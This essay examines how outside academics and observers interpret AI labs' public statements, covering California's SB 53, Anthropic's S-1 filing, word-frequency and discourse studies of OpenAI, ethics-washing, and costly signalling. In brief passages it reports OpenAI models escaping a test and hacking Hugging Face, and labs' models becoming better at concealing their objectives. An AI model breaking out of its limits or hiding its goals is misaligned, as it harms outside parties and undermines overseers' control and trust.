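# How outside academic observers assess AI labs' public communications and stated intentions

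## What AI labs say in public, and who studies it from outside

AI labs are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. They publish a great deal about what their models can do, which dangers they see, what they expect over the next few years and how they intend to act. Since the labs do most of their work in private, governments, investors, the public and outside observers depend heavily on this material. Outside observers are researchers who are not employed by the lab they study and who work mainly from public documents. They read the labs' statements to find out how a company's position has changed and what the company is likely to do, but they disagree about how much they can learn this way. Some think the labs are largely sincere, others see the statements as marketing or lobbying, and the labs offer their own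 explanations.

### The kinds of communication

Public statements differ in whom they address and in what happens to the speaker if they prove false. A mission statement addresses nearly everyone, from recruits and donors to officials, but it is unsettled whether a founding mission can bind a lab in court. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the company, arguing that it had violated its original nonprofit structure by becoming a for-profit corporation. According to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026), the jury rejected the claims after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation because Musk had missed a three-year deadline for suing. Neither the judge nor the jury ruled on the merits.

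Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, so its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a stated purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". The company must also report periodically on how it has served the people it affects. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that Anthropic's reports so far describe effort rather than results.

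Product announcements address customers and the press, and a false one can lose customers or draw a complaint under consumer-protection law. Leaders' essays and interviews reach a wider readership, including legislators and rival labs, and being wrong in them usually damages only reputation. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, recalls that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. No regulator will fine him if that estimate is too high. But candour can still create legal risk. Anthropic warns investors in the filing that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation", a line Chakravorti highlights.

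Policy submissions go to lawmakers and regulators. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen an AI safety law that it had earlier opposed. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the request came after OpenAI's own models had escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Such a request is a position, which can't be true or false, though the facts a company offers in support of it can be. A lab that reverses its position risks having the old one quoted back to it.

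In a safety framework, a lab states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The readers are mostly regulators and specialists. A lab that ignored its own framework used to risk little beyond embarrassment, but California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) now requires large developers to publish a framework, comply with it and review it at least once a year (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Large developers may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about their compliance, and no frontier developer of any size may make one about catastrophic risk from its models. The ban does not cover statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

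The penalties under California's SB 53 are modest. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the explainer *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. Late changes to the bill cut the maximum from $10 million, according to a bill analysis for the California Assembly. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, so a $1 million fine would have little effect on the company, and the public finding of a violation would probably hurt more. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's.

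Labs publish reports on individual models, usually called system cards or model cards, for customers and technical readers. SB 53 also applies to these reports. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It may redact trade secrets and security details if it describes the kind of material removed and explains why. Large developers send summaries of the risks from models used internally to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential.

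Securities filings carry the heaviest consequences. A company that wants to sell shares to the public files a registration statement with the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission, normally on Form S-1 for a first offering. Under the U.S. Code's *Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement*, a buyer of the shares can sue the directors and everyone who signed the filing if the final version contains an untrue statement of material fact or an omission that makes it misleading. The buyer does not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive.

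American law shields many corporate forecasts from lawsuits, but this statutory protection excludes forecasts a company makes in connection with an initial public offering. Courts can still protect those forecasts under a doctrine called "bespeaks caution". According to the law firm Venable's guide *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024), the doctrine generally applies if sufficient cautionary language accompanies the forecast and the speaker had no intent to deceive. Lawyers for a lab that is going public therefore have a strong reason to include every warning they can think of. By Chakravorti's count, the risk section of Anthropic's filing takes up 69,800 of its 240,000 words. These warnings are poor evidence of what Anthropic's leaders fear most, though some may well express it.

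### Four things a sentence can do

One document can contain product descriptions, predictions, statements of intent and commitments, so observers have to sort its claims by type before they can test any of them.

In its filing, Anthropic states that "our models write a large and growing share of our code", a clause Nolan quotes. This is a description, so the test is whether it was accurate when written, and only Anthropic has the records to check. Outsiders can check some other descriptions by trying the product, as Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues did with GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, in an experiment on 758 management consultants. According to the abstract on Mollick's Wharton faculty page, on 18 tasks within the model's range, consultants with access to it completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster than those without. On a task the researchers had chosen to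 be beyond its range, those with access were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution. An unqualified claim that the model makes professionals more productive would have been accurate for the 18 tasks but wrong for the other one.

A prediction can't be checked until its outcome is known. Anthropic says that its models have become better at concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are (roughly, whether they pursue the goals their developers intend) "may decline as a result". This is almost untestable, because "may" is compatible with a decline, an improvement or no change. Numerical forecasts are better, but judging a forecaster requires a series of comparable ones. Amodei's 10% to 25% estimate concerns a single event, and if it happened, nobody would be left to score the forecast.

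Stated intentions need to be checked against later conduct. The S-1 describes the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has the power to elect a majority of Anthropic's board, as "intended to operate as an independent body of financially disinterested trustees". The trustees' conduct when they disagree with the managers will show whether it does. A company can also carefully avoid stating an intention. When Anthropic (2026) announced in June that it had submitted a confidential draft of the filing, it wrote that the step "gives us the option to go public". It filed publicly in October, so readers who had taken the June notice as a plan were right, although Anthropic had not stated one.

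Commitments are public promises of specified conduct that others can later check. In 2023 seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its faults), watermarking AI output and public reporting. Observers can assess compliance by comparing what a company did with what it promised. This works better the more specific the promise is, and the word "will" does not make a promise firm. On the cover of the S-1, Anthropic says that it "will" issue a single share carrying 50.1% of the vote on most matters to a company of its co-founders just before the offering closes. That would be easy to check, but the same cover carries a notice that the information "is not complete and may be changed". Conditional promises are also hard to assess. By Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic will carry out one part of its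 "Pacing the Frontier" plan by itself and the rest only if the whole industry joins. Until then, observers cannot measure compliance on the larger part.

Forecasts, plans and commitments call for different tests, which are easy to confuse. A lab that forecasts a breakthrough by a certain year and misses has made an error but hasn't broken a promise. A lab that drops a plan may have learned something. A lab that drops a commitment owes an explanation to the people who relied on it, even if its reasons are good. California now requires roughly this when a lab rewrites its framework.

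### The observers

Scholars of language and information study the wording of labs' public statements, some by counting words and others by reading closely for how a text assigns authority and blame. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, gathered 424 articles from OpenAI's website and 30 research publications that used some form of the word "ethics", spanning December 2015 to July 2025. They sensibly separated writing for general readers from writing for academics, because a change in the mix of audiences could otherwise look like a change in OpenAI's views. They studied only what OpenAI chose to publish, and they recommend that later researchers compare these statements with technical practice.

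Economists and management researchers can compare what the labs say about productivity or jobs with evidence they collect themselves from offices and classrooms. Mollick, who teaches at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, studies how AI affects work, entrepreneurship and education. Chakravorti, the dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, compared Anthropic's prospectus with a register of 103 AI risks that he had assembled in research with the charity Oxfam. He found that the prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of workers' skills, and he proposed that Anthropic publish a second document on the harms to people other than investors. The proposal may be good, but this limited coverage is weak evidence of Anthropic's priorities because, as Chakravorti himself points out, a prospectus exists to tell investors about risks to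 investors.

Governance researchers turn commitments into criteria and score companies against them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) relies on public information alone. An earlier assessment by the journalist Melissa Heikkilä for MIT Technology Review relied on the companies' answers to questions. Six of the seven original signatories replied. Scoring from public information penalises a lab that kept a commitment but published nothing about it, while a questionnaire lets the company describe its own performance. Other governance researchers study the rules. *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Ziosi and twelve co-authors, examines the choices California faces in putting SB 53 into practice.

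Academic and non-academic work on the labs overlaps. The scoring study used Heikkilä's journalism as a point of comparison, and Chakravorti's register came out of work with a charity. Think tanks, advocacy groups and bloggers often read new documents faster than universities can, but many of them want a particular outcome. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that the law provides "no systematic way to verify compliance", so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. This point is worth checking because the group was arguing against the law as a national model. The statute does provide for reports and disclosures, but its central section does not provide for routine audits.

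Observers can form opposite impressions of the same document. Nolan, a technology reporter, called Anthropic's S-1 "perhaps the wildest set of risk disclosures ever seen" from a company about to go public. Mowshowitz, who has followed Anthropic for years, thought the filing played the danger down "quite a lot" and that the company was trying to sound normal. Both can be right, because Nolan was comparing the filing with other companies' prospectuses, while Mowshowitz seems to have been comparing it with what Anthropic says elsewhere.

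### From wording to conduct

An observer who wants to predict what a company will do from a statement it publishes must infer what the statement means, then what belief or plan it reflects, then whether that belief or plan will guide anyone's actions. Any of these inferences can be wrong even if the others are right.

Labs' statements are hard to interpret mostly because their terms are ambiguous. "Policy" may refer to a government's rules or, in machine learning, to the procedure a trained system uses to pick its next action. "AGI", artificial general intelligence, loosely means an AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, but the labs define it differently. Genre also matters, because a warning in a prospectus serves a legal purpose that the same warning in an essay does not.

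A clear statement may still not express what anyone at the company thinks. The speaker may want to impress investors, reassure a regulator or attract staff, and such statements can be made and abandoned without consequence. Observers therefore give more weight to costly signals, which harm the sender either immediately or if it backs down. These can mislead too, and CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, cautions that not all signals are intentional and that officials may misinterpret them if they lack the context. It can also be unclear who speaks for a company of several thousand people. Courts may face the same problems under SB 53, because its good-faith exception makes a lab's liability for a false statement depend partly on what the lab believed. A cautious lab can also reduce its risk under the ban on false statements by saying less wherever disclosure is not compulsory.

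A sincere plan can still fail because money runs short, a rival moves first, the leadership changes or new evidence emerges. Outsiders may also be unable to see the conduct that would show whether a lab meant what it said. Even when they can see it, a lab may have acted in line with its plan for some other reason. Before California's SB 53, a lab that kept to its safety framework did so more or less by choice. A large developer that does so now may be following its own plan or complying with the law, and outsiders cannot tell which.

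## How researchers measure and interpret the labs' wording

Researchers who want to infer a lab's aims from its statements can count words and phrases across hundreds of documents or read a few dozen closely. Counting can reveal changes too gradual for a reader to notice, and other people can repeat the work. Close reading takes more judgement but can catch what a count misses. Much of this research looks at how often the labs write about "safety" and how seldom they write about "ethics". Critics see this as evasion, though "safety" may simply be the better word for what the labs are describing.

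### Counting words at OpenAI

Wilfley and colleagues chose OpenAI because they judged it the only company that met all four of their requirements. OpenAI builds models at the technical frontier, has used terms such as "ethics" and "safety" in public for at least five years, keeps a dated archive, and has models that exceed a size threshold taken from the EU's AI Act. Studying one company let them combine counting with close reading, but left them nothing to compare OpenAI with.

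The researchers collected all 424 web articles publicly available in the News and Research sections of OpenAI's site. They also searched 180 publications, found some form of "ethic" in 31, and kept the 30 that readers could reach through OpenAI's site. Because they chose those 30 for containing the word, only the full set of 180 can show how common the word is in the publications.

Software then converted the text to lower case, stripped out punctuation and very common words, and reduced each remaining word to its dictionary form. The researchers sorted related words into 75 concepts, so that "safe", "safely" and "safety" count as one, and totalled each concept by year. These are some of their totals for the website:

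| Concept | 2017 | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe | 16 | 121 | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |
| risk | 0 | 19 | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 |
| policy | 143 | 27 | 20 | 92 | 122 | 57 |
| alignment | 0 | 5 | 57 | 37 | 40 | 18 |
| responsible | 0 | 8 | 5 | 50 | 28 | 37 |
| ethics | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 |

A form of "ethic" appears in 16 of the 424 web articles (3.8%) but in 31 of the 180 publications (17.2%). Wilfley and colleagues infer that OpenAI uses the word mostly where academic readers expect it. They may be right, but research papers are also much longer than web posts. A 10,000-word paper is more than twelve times as long as an 800-word announcement, so length alone could produce a gap this large. The researchers add that outside co-authors seem to encourage the word, since two of the three papers that use it most had them. But three papers is a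 very small sample, and judging the effect would require knowing how many of the 149 papers without the word also had outside co-authors.

### What the yearly totals can support

The ratio of "safe" group words to "ethics" in OpenAI's articles shows that "ethics" is rare, but it is useless for tracing a trend. In 2024 the "safe" group appears 687 times and "ethics" 7 times, a ratio of about 98. In 2023 the figures are 384 and 1. Mentions of "ethics" relative to the "safe" group therefore almost quadrupled within a year, but a single extra mention in 2023 would have cut that year's ratio to 192. In 2022 "ethics" does not appear at all, so there is no ratio to calculate. The 2024 article that uses the word most announces the appointment of Scott Schools as chief compliance officer, and "ethics" comes up only because it was part of his previous job title at Uber.

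The "ethics" row is also odd. It totals 16 across all years, which is the number of articles that contain the word. But Wilfley and colleagues read those articles and found that 11 used it once and the other five used it two or three times, for a total of 21 to 26 mentions. The row may count articles while the "safe" row counts mentions, or it may leave out forms such as "ethical". "Safe" appears 1,688 times over the whole period, which is about 106 times as often as "ethics" by the table's count and 65 to 80 times as often by the researchers' own reading. The main finding still holds, but the exact ratio is unreliable.

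Raw word counts also rise whenever a company publishes more, and the researchers did not divide theirs by the amount of text. Between 2022 and 2023, the count of "safe" grew sixfold, "risk" and "policy" more than fourfold, and "responsible" tenfold. A likely reason that words with such different uses all increased is that OpenAI was writing more after it released ChatGPT at the end of 2022.

Counting mentions per thousand words corrects for how much a lab publishes. Suppose a lab publishes 50 articles of 800 words in one year, with 80 mentions of "safety", and 200 such articles the next year, with 320 mentions. The total quadruples, but the rate stays at two mentions per thousand words. The rate per article also stays level here, but it would mislead if the articles grew longer. The share of articles that contain the word is also useful, because a long policy document that repeats the word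 counts only once. Counts of "AGI" in successive versions of OpenAI's principles need the same correction for length.

Comparing two words within the same year also avoids the problem, since both counts come from the same body of text. In 2022 "alignment" appears 57 times and "safe" 64 times, while in 2024 they appear 40 and 687 times. More publishing could not have made the count for "alignment" fall, so this is better evidence of a change in emphasis than anything in the "ethics" row. At least on the website, the change doesn't fit well with Wilfley and colleagues' conclusion that OpenAI absorbed ethics into a framing of "safety and alignment". They saw "alignment" becoming more prominent in the research papers, so OpenAI may have started using the term mainly with a more technical audience.

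The 2025 column covers only about seven months, so the drop in "safe" from 687 to 322 overstates the decline. At the same pace, the total would have reached roughly 550 by the end of December. "Responsible" had already passed its 2024 total by July. The estimate for "safe" assumes that OpenAI publishes evenly through the year, and a big autumn launch would break that assumption. Comparing January to July with the same months of earlier years would be more reliable.

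### Phrases, clusters and labels

Counting single words also hides changes of meaning. "Policy" appears a similar number of times in 2017 (143) and 2024 (122), but the 2017 phrases include "policy gradient", a technique for training AI systems by reward, while the recent ones include "usage policy" and "policy proposals". To find such shifts, Wilfley and colleagues extracted common two- and three-word phrases. They used a language model to turn each phrase into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for phrases with similar meanings. An algorithm then searched for dense groups of phrases, without a preset number of groups, and the researchers read and named each group.

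The phrases containing "safety" also changed. In 2019 "safety gym environment" was prominent. Safety Gym was OpenAI's set of software environments for testing AI systems, and its name probably accounts for much of the rise in mentions of "safe" from 30 in 2018 to 121 in 2019, and of the fall to 27 a year later. Later phrases included "safety bounty" and "safety incident", followed by the name of a safety and security committee. By 2025 they included "safety check" and "safety testing". The researchers conclude that "safety" came to stand for compliance and evaluation more than for ethics. The phrases support that reading, because most of them name procedures.

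The researchers plotted the groups on a two-dimensional map and found that topics on the website overlapped heavily, while those in the research papers stayed more distinct. They take this to mean that OpenAI combines many concerns into a single story about "AI safety" when it addresses the public. Genre could also explain the difference, because a research paper usually deals with one problem, whereas an announcement of a new model has to cover testing, security, misuse and usage rules in a page or two. Mapping another company's announcements would help to separate these explanations.

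Finally, Wilfley and colleagues manually audited the articles that used a form of "ethic" or carried a safety label. OpenAI had tagged 52 Research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only 7 of them used "ethics" in the text. In the News section, 3 of the 38 articles tagged "Safety" used the word. Wilfley and colleagues treat the tagged pages as further evidence that the word contributes little. The mismatch in the Research articles is suggestive, because OpenAI labeled them with "ethics" but rarely used the word in them. Still, an article about biased outputs could deserve the tag without containing the word.

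The researchers also found from archived copies of OpenAI's site that "Planning for AGI and beyond", a 2023 article, was first tagged "Safety & Alignment" and later only "Safety". They argue that OpenAI uses its tags to signal how it wants people to see its work. The change matches the decline of "alignment" in the yearly totals, but a routine reorganisation of the website would produce the same change. If every page lost the old tag on the same day, reorganisation would be the more likely explanation.

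### Reading for authority and blame

Counting uses of the word "responsible" does not show whether a company is accepting responsibility for harm or asking its customers to use a product responsibly. Critical discourse analysis is meant to catch such differences through close reading of how a text's wording distributes authority, responsibility and legitimacy. For example, "our safeguards failed" and "we released the model without adequate safeguards" could describe the same event, but only the second attributes it to a decision by the company.

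De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, applied the method to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which they chose using data on chatbot market share. They left out Microsoft because most of its documents addressed other businesses. They used Google to search each company's website for pages containing any of seven words: harm, trust, safety, transparency, accountability, mitigation or responsibility. They took the top 25 results for each company, excluding duplicates, marketing and irrelevant pages. The resulting 75 documents were 38 updates, 28 opinion or perspective pieces and 9 help or research pages.

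To code the documents, the first author read a random selection and drafted a list of codes (labels for passages), such as "Developer Responsibility" or "Enforcement Limitations". The second author helped revise the list, and both then coded five more documents per company independently, refined the definitions and repeated the exercise. After that, the first author coded the whole set alone. Further codes recorded how the companies made their case, including their use of metaphor. Finally, the team looked for patterns, omissions and alternative interpretations across the documents. The team published the documents and the codebook, but in its account of the coding it gave no figure for how often the two coders agreed.

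De and colleagues found that the companies spoke readily about responsibility and shared it among many parties. OpenAI declared, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". Anthropic wrote, "We know we can't do this work alone" and invited researchers, policy experts and other companies to help. Google asked governments and civil society for guidance and warned that users might trust a system more than it deserved. The researchers distinguish this forward-looking responsibility from accountability, by which they mean an obligation to explain and justify harm that has already happened. They say the companies were vague about accountability, and the documents did not make clear who would face consequences.

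The companies described their own governance committees and policies at length and supported some outside checks, such as independent evaluations and mandatory publication of risk policies. They also tried to limit what governments would do. Google recommended "a cautious approach for governments regarding liability for AI systems", and Anthropic wanted regulation to be "as surgical as possible", arguing that burdensome or illogical rules would damage the cause of preventing catastrophes. De and colleagues read such passages as attempts to keep authority inside the companies while appearing open to participation. The passages are equally compatible with a sincere belief that bad regulation would discredit good regulation.

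The companies' lists of risks ran from bias and misinformation to biological weapons and systems that deceive their makers. They presented safety as a cycle of testing, release, monitoring and correction. OpenAI, for example, wrote that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab". De and colleagues argue that this emphasis on unpredictability gives the companies room to fail. It does, but OpenAI's statement is also true, and a lab that claimed to foresee every misuse would deserve less trust. The researchers also think that comparisons with nuclear plants and aircraft testing lend the companies legitimacy. But governments regulate both industries heavily, so a legislator could fairly use the same comparisons to argue for stricter AI rules.

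The finding on accountability is the firmest, because a page specifying who would compensate an injured user, and under what conditions, would have counted against it. However, the finding lacks a comparison with other industries. Courts and legislatures usually decide who pays for harm, and the safety pages of a carmaker or drug company may omit the same information. De and colleagues searched for "responsibility", "accountability" and "mitigation" and then reported all three as central themes. The presence of those themes therefore shows little, though the search did not determine how the companies handled them.

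The researchers acknowledge that they had no internal documents, that they studied only three companies, and that their readings "remain situated" and do not generalise. They also note that corporate language changes quickly and recommend studies over time. Their documents date from different periods, since they collected them in 2025 but one OpenAI page lists GPT-4 as the company's latest model. The collection also predates OpenAI's request in August 2026 that California strengthen its AI safety law, which a reader would not have predicted from a general account of companies resisting oversight.

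### What counts as ethics-washing

Both groups of researchers worry that labs use moral language to protect their reputations. The usual name for this is "ethics-washing", modelled on "greenwashing". People who use the term disagree about whether it implies dishonesty.

Some definitions of ethics-washing clearly require insincerity. The Carnegie Council, an ethics organisation in New York, defines the practice as "feigning ethical consideration" to improve how others see a person or organisation. Yang and Du, philosophers at Tongji University in Shanghai, require both a hypocritical motive and a false result. *Ethics-washing and Us-washing* (Harcourt, 2026) compares the practice to "getting a clean bill of health from a dishonest doctor". Under these definitions, a critic has to show what the people at the company believed.

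Wilfley and colleagues define ethics-washing more loosely, as using ethics as a reputational asset without letting it bind the company's decisions. Executives could do this while believing everything they say. In March 2019, for instance, Google announced an outside council to advise it on ethical questions about AI, then dissolved it nine days later after criticism of its membership. The council's advice would not have bound Google's product teams, which is enough to count as ethics-washing under this looser definition. Stricter definitions leave the case open, because the executives who set up the council may have sincerely wanted advice.

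The looser definition suits outside observers better because they can often find out whether a body has power or a promise has conditions, while motives are mostly hidden from them. But most readers will take the word "washing" as an accusation of deceit, so a researcher who has shown only a gap between words and constraints would do better to call it a gap.

Wilfley and colleagues write that their results "identified significant ethics washing". Their study documents OpenAI's vocabulary well, but it does not show ethics-washing. Their main result is that OpenAI hardly mentions ethics, and a company can't easily improve its reputation with a word it hardly uses. Their definition also covers companies that use "safety", "trust" and "responsibility" selectively and avoid the language of justice. Under this looser definition, the charge is that OpenAI's talk of safety fails to constrain its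 decisions, which counting words can't establish. That would take evidence about decisions, such as studies of what the labs' own research papers investigate.

The related term "safetywashing" has a more technical meaning. *Safetywashing (2024)* uses it for presenting improvements in capability as advances in safety. The study compared dozens of models' scores on many safety benchmarks, which are standard tests, with measures of their general ability. Many of the safety scores correlated closely with general ability and with the computing power used in training. On a benchmark like that, a lab that builds a more capable model will get a better safety score even if it did no work on safety. Its announcement might report the score accurately and still mislead. This version of the charge is easier to test because a researcher can calculate the correlation without knowing the lab's motives.

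### Whether "safety" is an evasion

The labs could reply that they write about safety because they work on safety. "Ethics" covers topics as different as plagiarism and the meaning of a good life, while "safety testing" names an activity that engineers can plan and carry out. If "safety" is the more exact word, its growing use may show that the labs' work has become more concrete, and the rarity of "ethics" would not be a sign of bad intent.

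*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) gives this reply some philosophical support. It argues that research belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. By that standard, work on bias, privacy and misinformation is safety work, and a lab that publishes it under that heading isn't avoiding anything. The nine terms in Wilfley and colleagues' published table do not include "bias", "privacy" or "fairness", so the table can't show whether OpenAI neglected these subjects or discussed them at length under another name. The researchers do report that words such as "bias" and "discrimination" rarely occurred alongside "ethics", but "ethics" was itself so rare that hardly any word could have occurred alongside it often.

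However, Harding and Kirk-Giannini also observe that many researchers who would accept the broad definition speak and act as if AI safety were about catastrophes from future systems. A company can likewise define safety broadly on its website and more narrowly where the definition has consequences. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) finds that the labs' safety frameworks concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems. Most contain no threshold that would trigger action over racial discrimination, though NVIDIA's and Cohere's are exceptions. The difference may be justified, since many countries already prohibit discrimination but have few rules about loss of control. Still, a reader who sees "safety" 687 times on a lab's website can't assume that the lab's framework covers all the topics the website includes under that word.

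Some questions also fall outside even the broad definition. Harding and Kirk-Giannini mention power and legitimacy, which are hard to express as the reduction of harm, and justice for people whom AI systems have already harmed. Even if a lab made its products very safe, it would remain an open question whether a private company should make such important decisions. These questions are the most likely to disappear if "safety" replaces "ethics" entirely. Wilfley and colleagues answer the objection in a similar way, arguing that an emphasis on "safety" favours staff who work on technical questions, risk and compliance, while a focus on "alignment" alienates affected communities, civil society and social scientists. This is a plausible account of how vocabulary can affect an organisation from within, but they did not study OpenAI's staffing or decisions.

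De and colleagues object to the companies deciding what "safety" means, not to the word itself. Their own definition covers inclusion, equitable access, transparency and accountability, which makes it even broader than Harding and Kirk-Giannini's.

OpenAI may also have changed its wording because the whole field did, in which case the change needs no explanation specific to OpenAI. Silva used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading AI conferences by their titles and abstracts. Between 2020 and 2025, the share on safety rose from 0.5% to 6.4% and overtook the share on ethics. Silva would reply that the leading labs help decide which risks the field studies, so OpenAI may have led the change as well as followed it. The figures can't show whether it led, followed or did both.

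The same study found that only 11% of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Part of this gap comes from the definitions, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that something is lost when "safety" replaces "ethics". Silva instructed the model to classify work on harms to people and groups, such as discrimination, as ethics, and work on misuse, loss of control and catastrophe as safety. Under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition, many of the same ethics papers would count as safety papers.

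### Whether critics find what they expect

Critical discourse analysis starts from the theory that powerful institutions use language to maintain their authority, so a reader who applies it may find confirmation in any text. In one document, for example, Google wrote that some uses of AI could transform society so much that leaving the decisions to companies "would be undemocratic". On its face, this limits corporate authority. De and colleagues conclude that by treating such cases as exceptional, Google strengthened its authority over all the others. If claiming and disclaiming authority both count as building it, it is hard to think of anything Google could have written that would count against the theory.

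Researchers sometimes state the answer they expect before presenting their analysis. Molina Avila (2025) examines how OpenAI writes about existential threats and present harms in *Catastrophic Yet Beneficial*, a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics. The introduction already describes OpenAI's discourse as "not merely a reflection of its ethical considerations but a strategic construction". This is weaker evidence of prejudgement than it looks, because people often write introductions last.

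Philosophers sympathetic to the critics have raised related concerns. Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, was an early critic of technology companies that used "ethics" to fend off regulation, but also warned that the backlash was trivialising ethics and moral philosophy. Harcourt coined "us-washing" for the habit of treating AI as bad and ourselves as good, which flatters critics. Both points are reasons to check whether a critic would read the same sentence differently if a charity had written it, though neither shows that any particular reading of a lab's documents is wrong.

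De and colleagues reply in part through their method. They developed their codes from the documents, had two people work on them, considered alternative interpretations and released their material so that others could disagree. They acknowledge that the method is interpretive, and they suggest surveys and experiments to find out how audiences respond to the labs' language. These are sensible precautions against carelessness, but they protect less against a shared assumption, because two coders who hold the same theory may agree and both be wrong. It would help to add a coder who thinks the labs are sincere, or to remove the company names and mix in passages from regulators and campaign groups.

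Researchers can also say in advance what would prove them wrong. Silva wrote down three expectations about how AI safety research treats racism and, for each, a result that would contradict it. One expectation was that research on race would stay out of the venues where safety research appears. It would have failed if research on race had grown alongside safety research at the main technical conferences. All three expectations held. Readers can see exactly where the choice of definitions still influenced the outcome.

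In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) checked the public documents of 200 of the world's largest companies for any acknowledgement of 24 AI risks. A language model coded relevant passages, and people checked every classification. Under this approach, a company gets credit for discussing discrimination even if it doesn't use the word "ethics", but one sentence counts as much as a whole chapter. The 100 largest companies included 13 developers of general-purpose AI. Eleven of them (85%) acknowledged discrimination, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that AI systems act against human goals or values.

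One would expect the reverse if companies generally used distant catastrophes to distract from present harms. However, the sample contains only companies listed on a stock exchange at the end of 2025. It therefore leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic and does not settle the matter for the labs that critics have in mind. It also includes an annual report from every company, where lawyers have more reason to mention discrimination because people can already sue over it. The results give more support to the critics' interest in power, since none of the 100 largest companies acknowledged the risk that AI will concentrate power in the hands of those who control it.

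## When a statement is evidence of intention

Observers who know exactly what a lab said must still decide how far to believe it. Employers have the same problem with job applicants, and governments have it with rival governments, so economists and political scientists have studied it for decades. They have concluded that a statement or an act is evidence of an intention only if a sender who has the intention is more likely to produce it than a sender who doesn't.

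### Cheap talk and costly signals

Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker can make or abandon without penalty. It can still be informative. When two people meet on a narrow pavement and one says "I'll go left", the other can safely believe it, because neither would gain from a lie. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk conveys less as the interests of speaker and listener diverge. A lab has little reason to mislead its customers about an hour of maintenance, but it gains if a regulator believes that it will always put safety first, whether or not this is true.

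Costly signals can be credible even when the sender's and receiver's interests conflict. In Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market, employers can't observe ability, but less able people find studying harder. A degree can therefore identify the able applicants even if it taught them nothing useful. James Fearon adapted the idea to international crises in 1997. A government has to pay to send troops to a border, and would be less willing to do so if it were bluffing. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) describes the general logic, which is that resolved senders can set themselves apart with a signal that unresolved senders are unlikely to send because of its cost.

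A large cost is evidence of a lab's intentions only if it deters insincere labs more than sincere ones. A lab may spend heavily to protect its models from theft, but any lab would do that, so outsiders learn little about its aims.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows how much a signal should change an observer's mind. Suppose that a "sincere" lab is one that intends to slow down when its safeguards fall behind its models, and that an observer starts out thinking a particular lab is as likely to be sincere as not. All the percentages in this example are invented. If 95% of sincere labs and 90% of other labs would publish a pledge to slow down, the probability that a lab with such a pledge is sincere is

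0.50 × 0.95 ÷ (0.50 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.90) = 0.51.

The pledge raises the observer's estimate of the probability that the lab is sincere from 50% to 51%. If 60% of sincere labs but only 10% of the others would carry out a costly pause, seeing a lab pause raises the estimate from 50% to 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.05), or 86%. The table adds two variations and shows what the estimate should be if the lab does nothing.

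| Signal | Sincere labs that send it | Other labs that send it | Chance of sincerity if sent | Chance if not sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge | 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% |
| Costly pause | 60% | 10% | 86% | 31% |
| Pause under outside pressure | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Pause that few labs can afford | 15% | 2% | 88% | 46% |

A lab's refusal to make the pledge is more informative than the pledge, because insincere labs are twice as likely as sincere ones to refuse. A pause is weaker evidence of sincerity when the lab is under outside pressure, because insincere labs then have a reason to pause too. And if a pause requires a sacrifice too large for most sincere labs to make, an observer shouldn't conclude much from a lab's decision not to pause. Rosenstock (2023) raises this problem in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, noting that signals requiring large sacrifices may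 be incompatible with competitive success.

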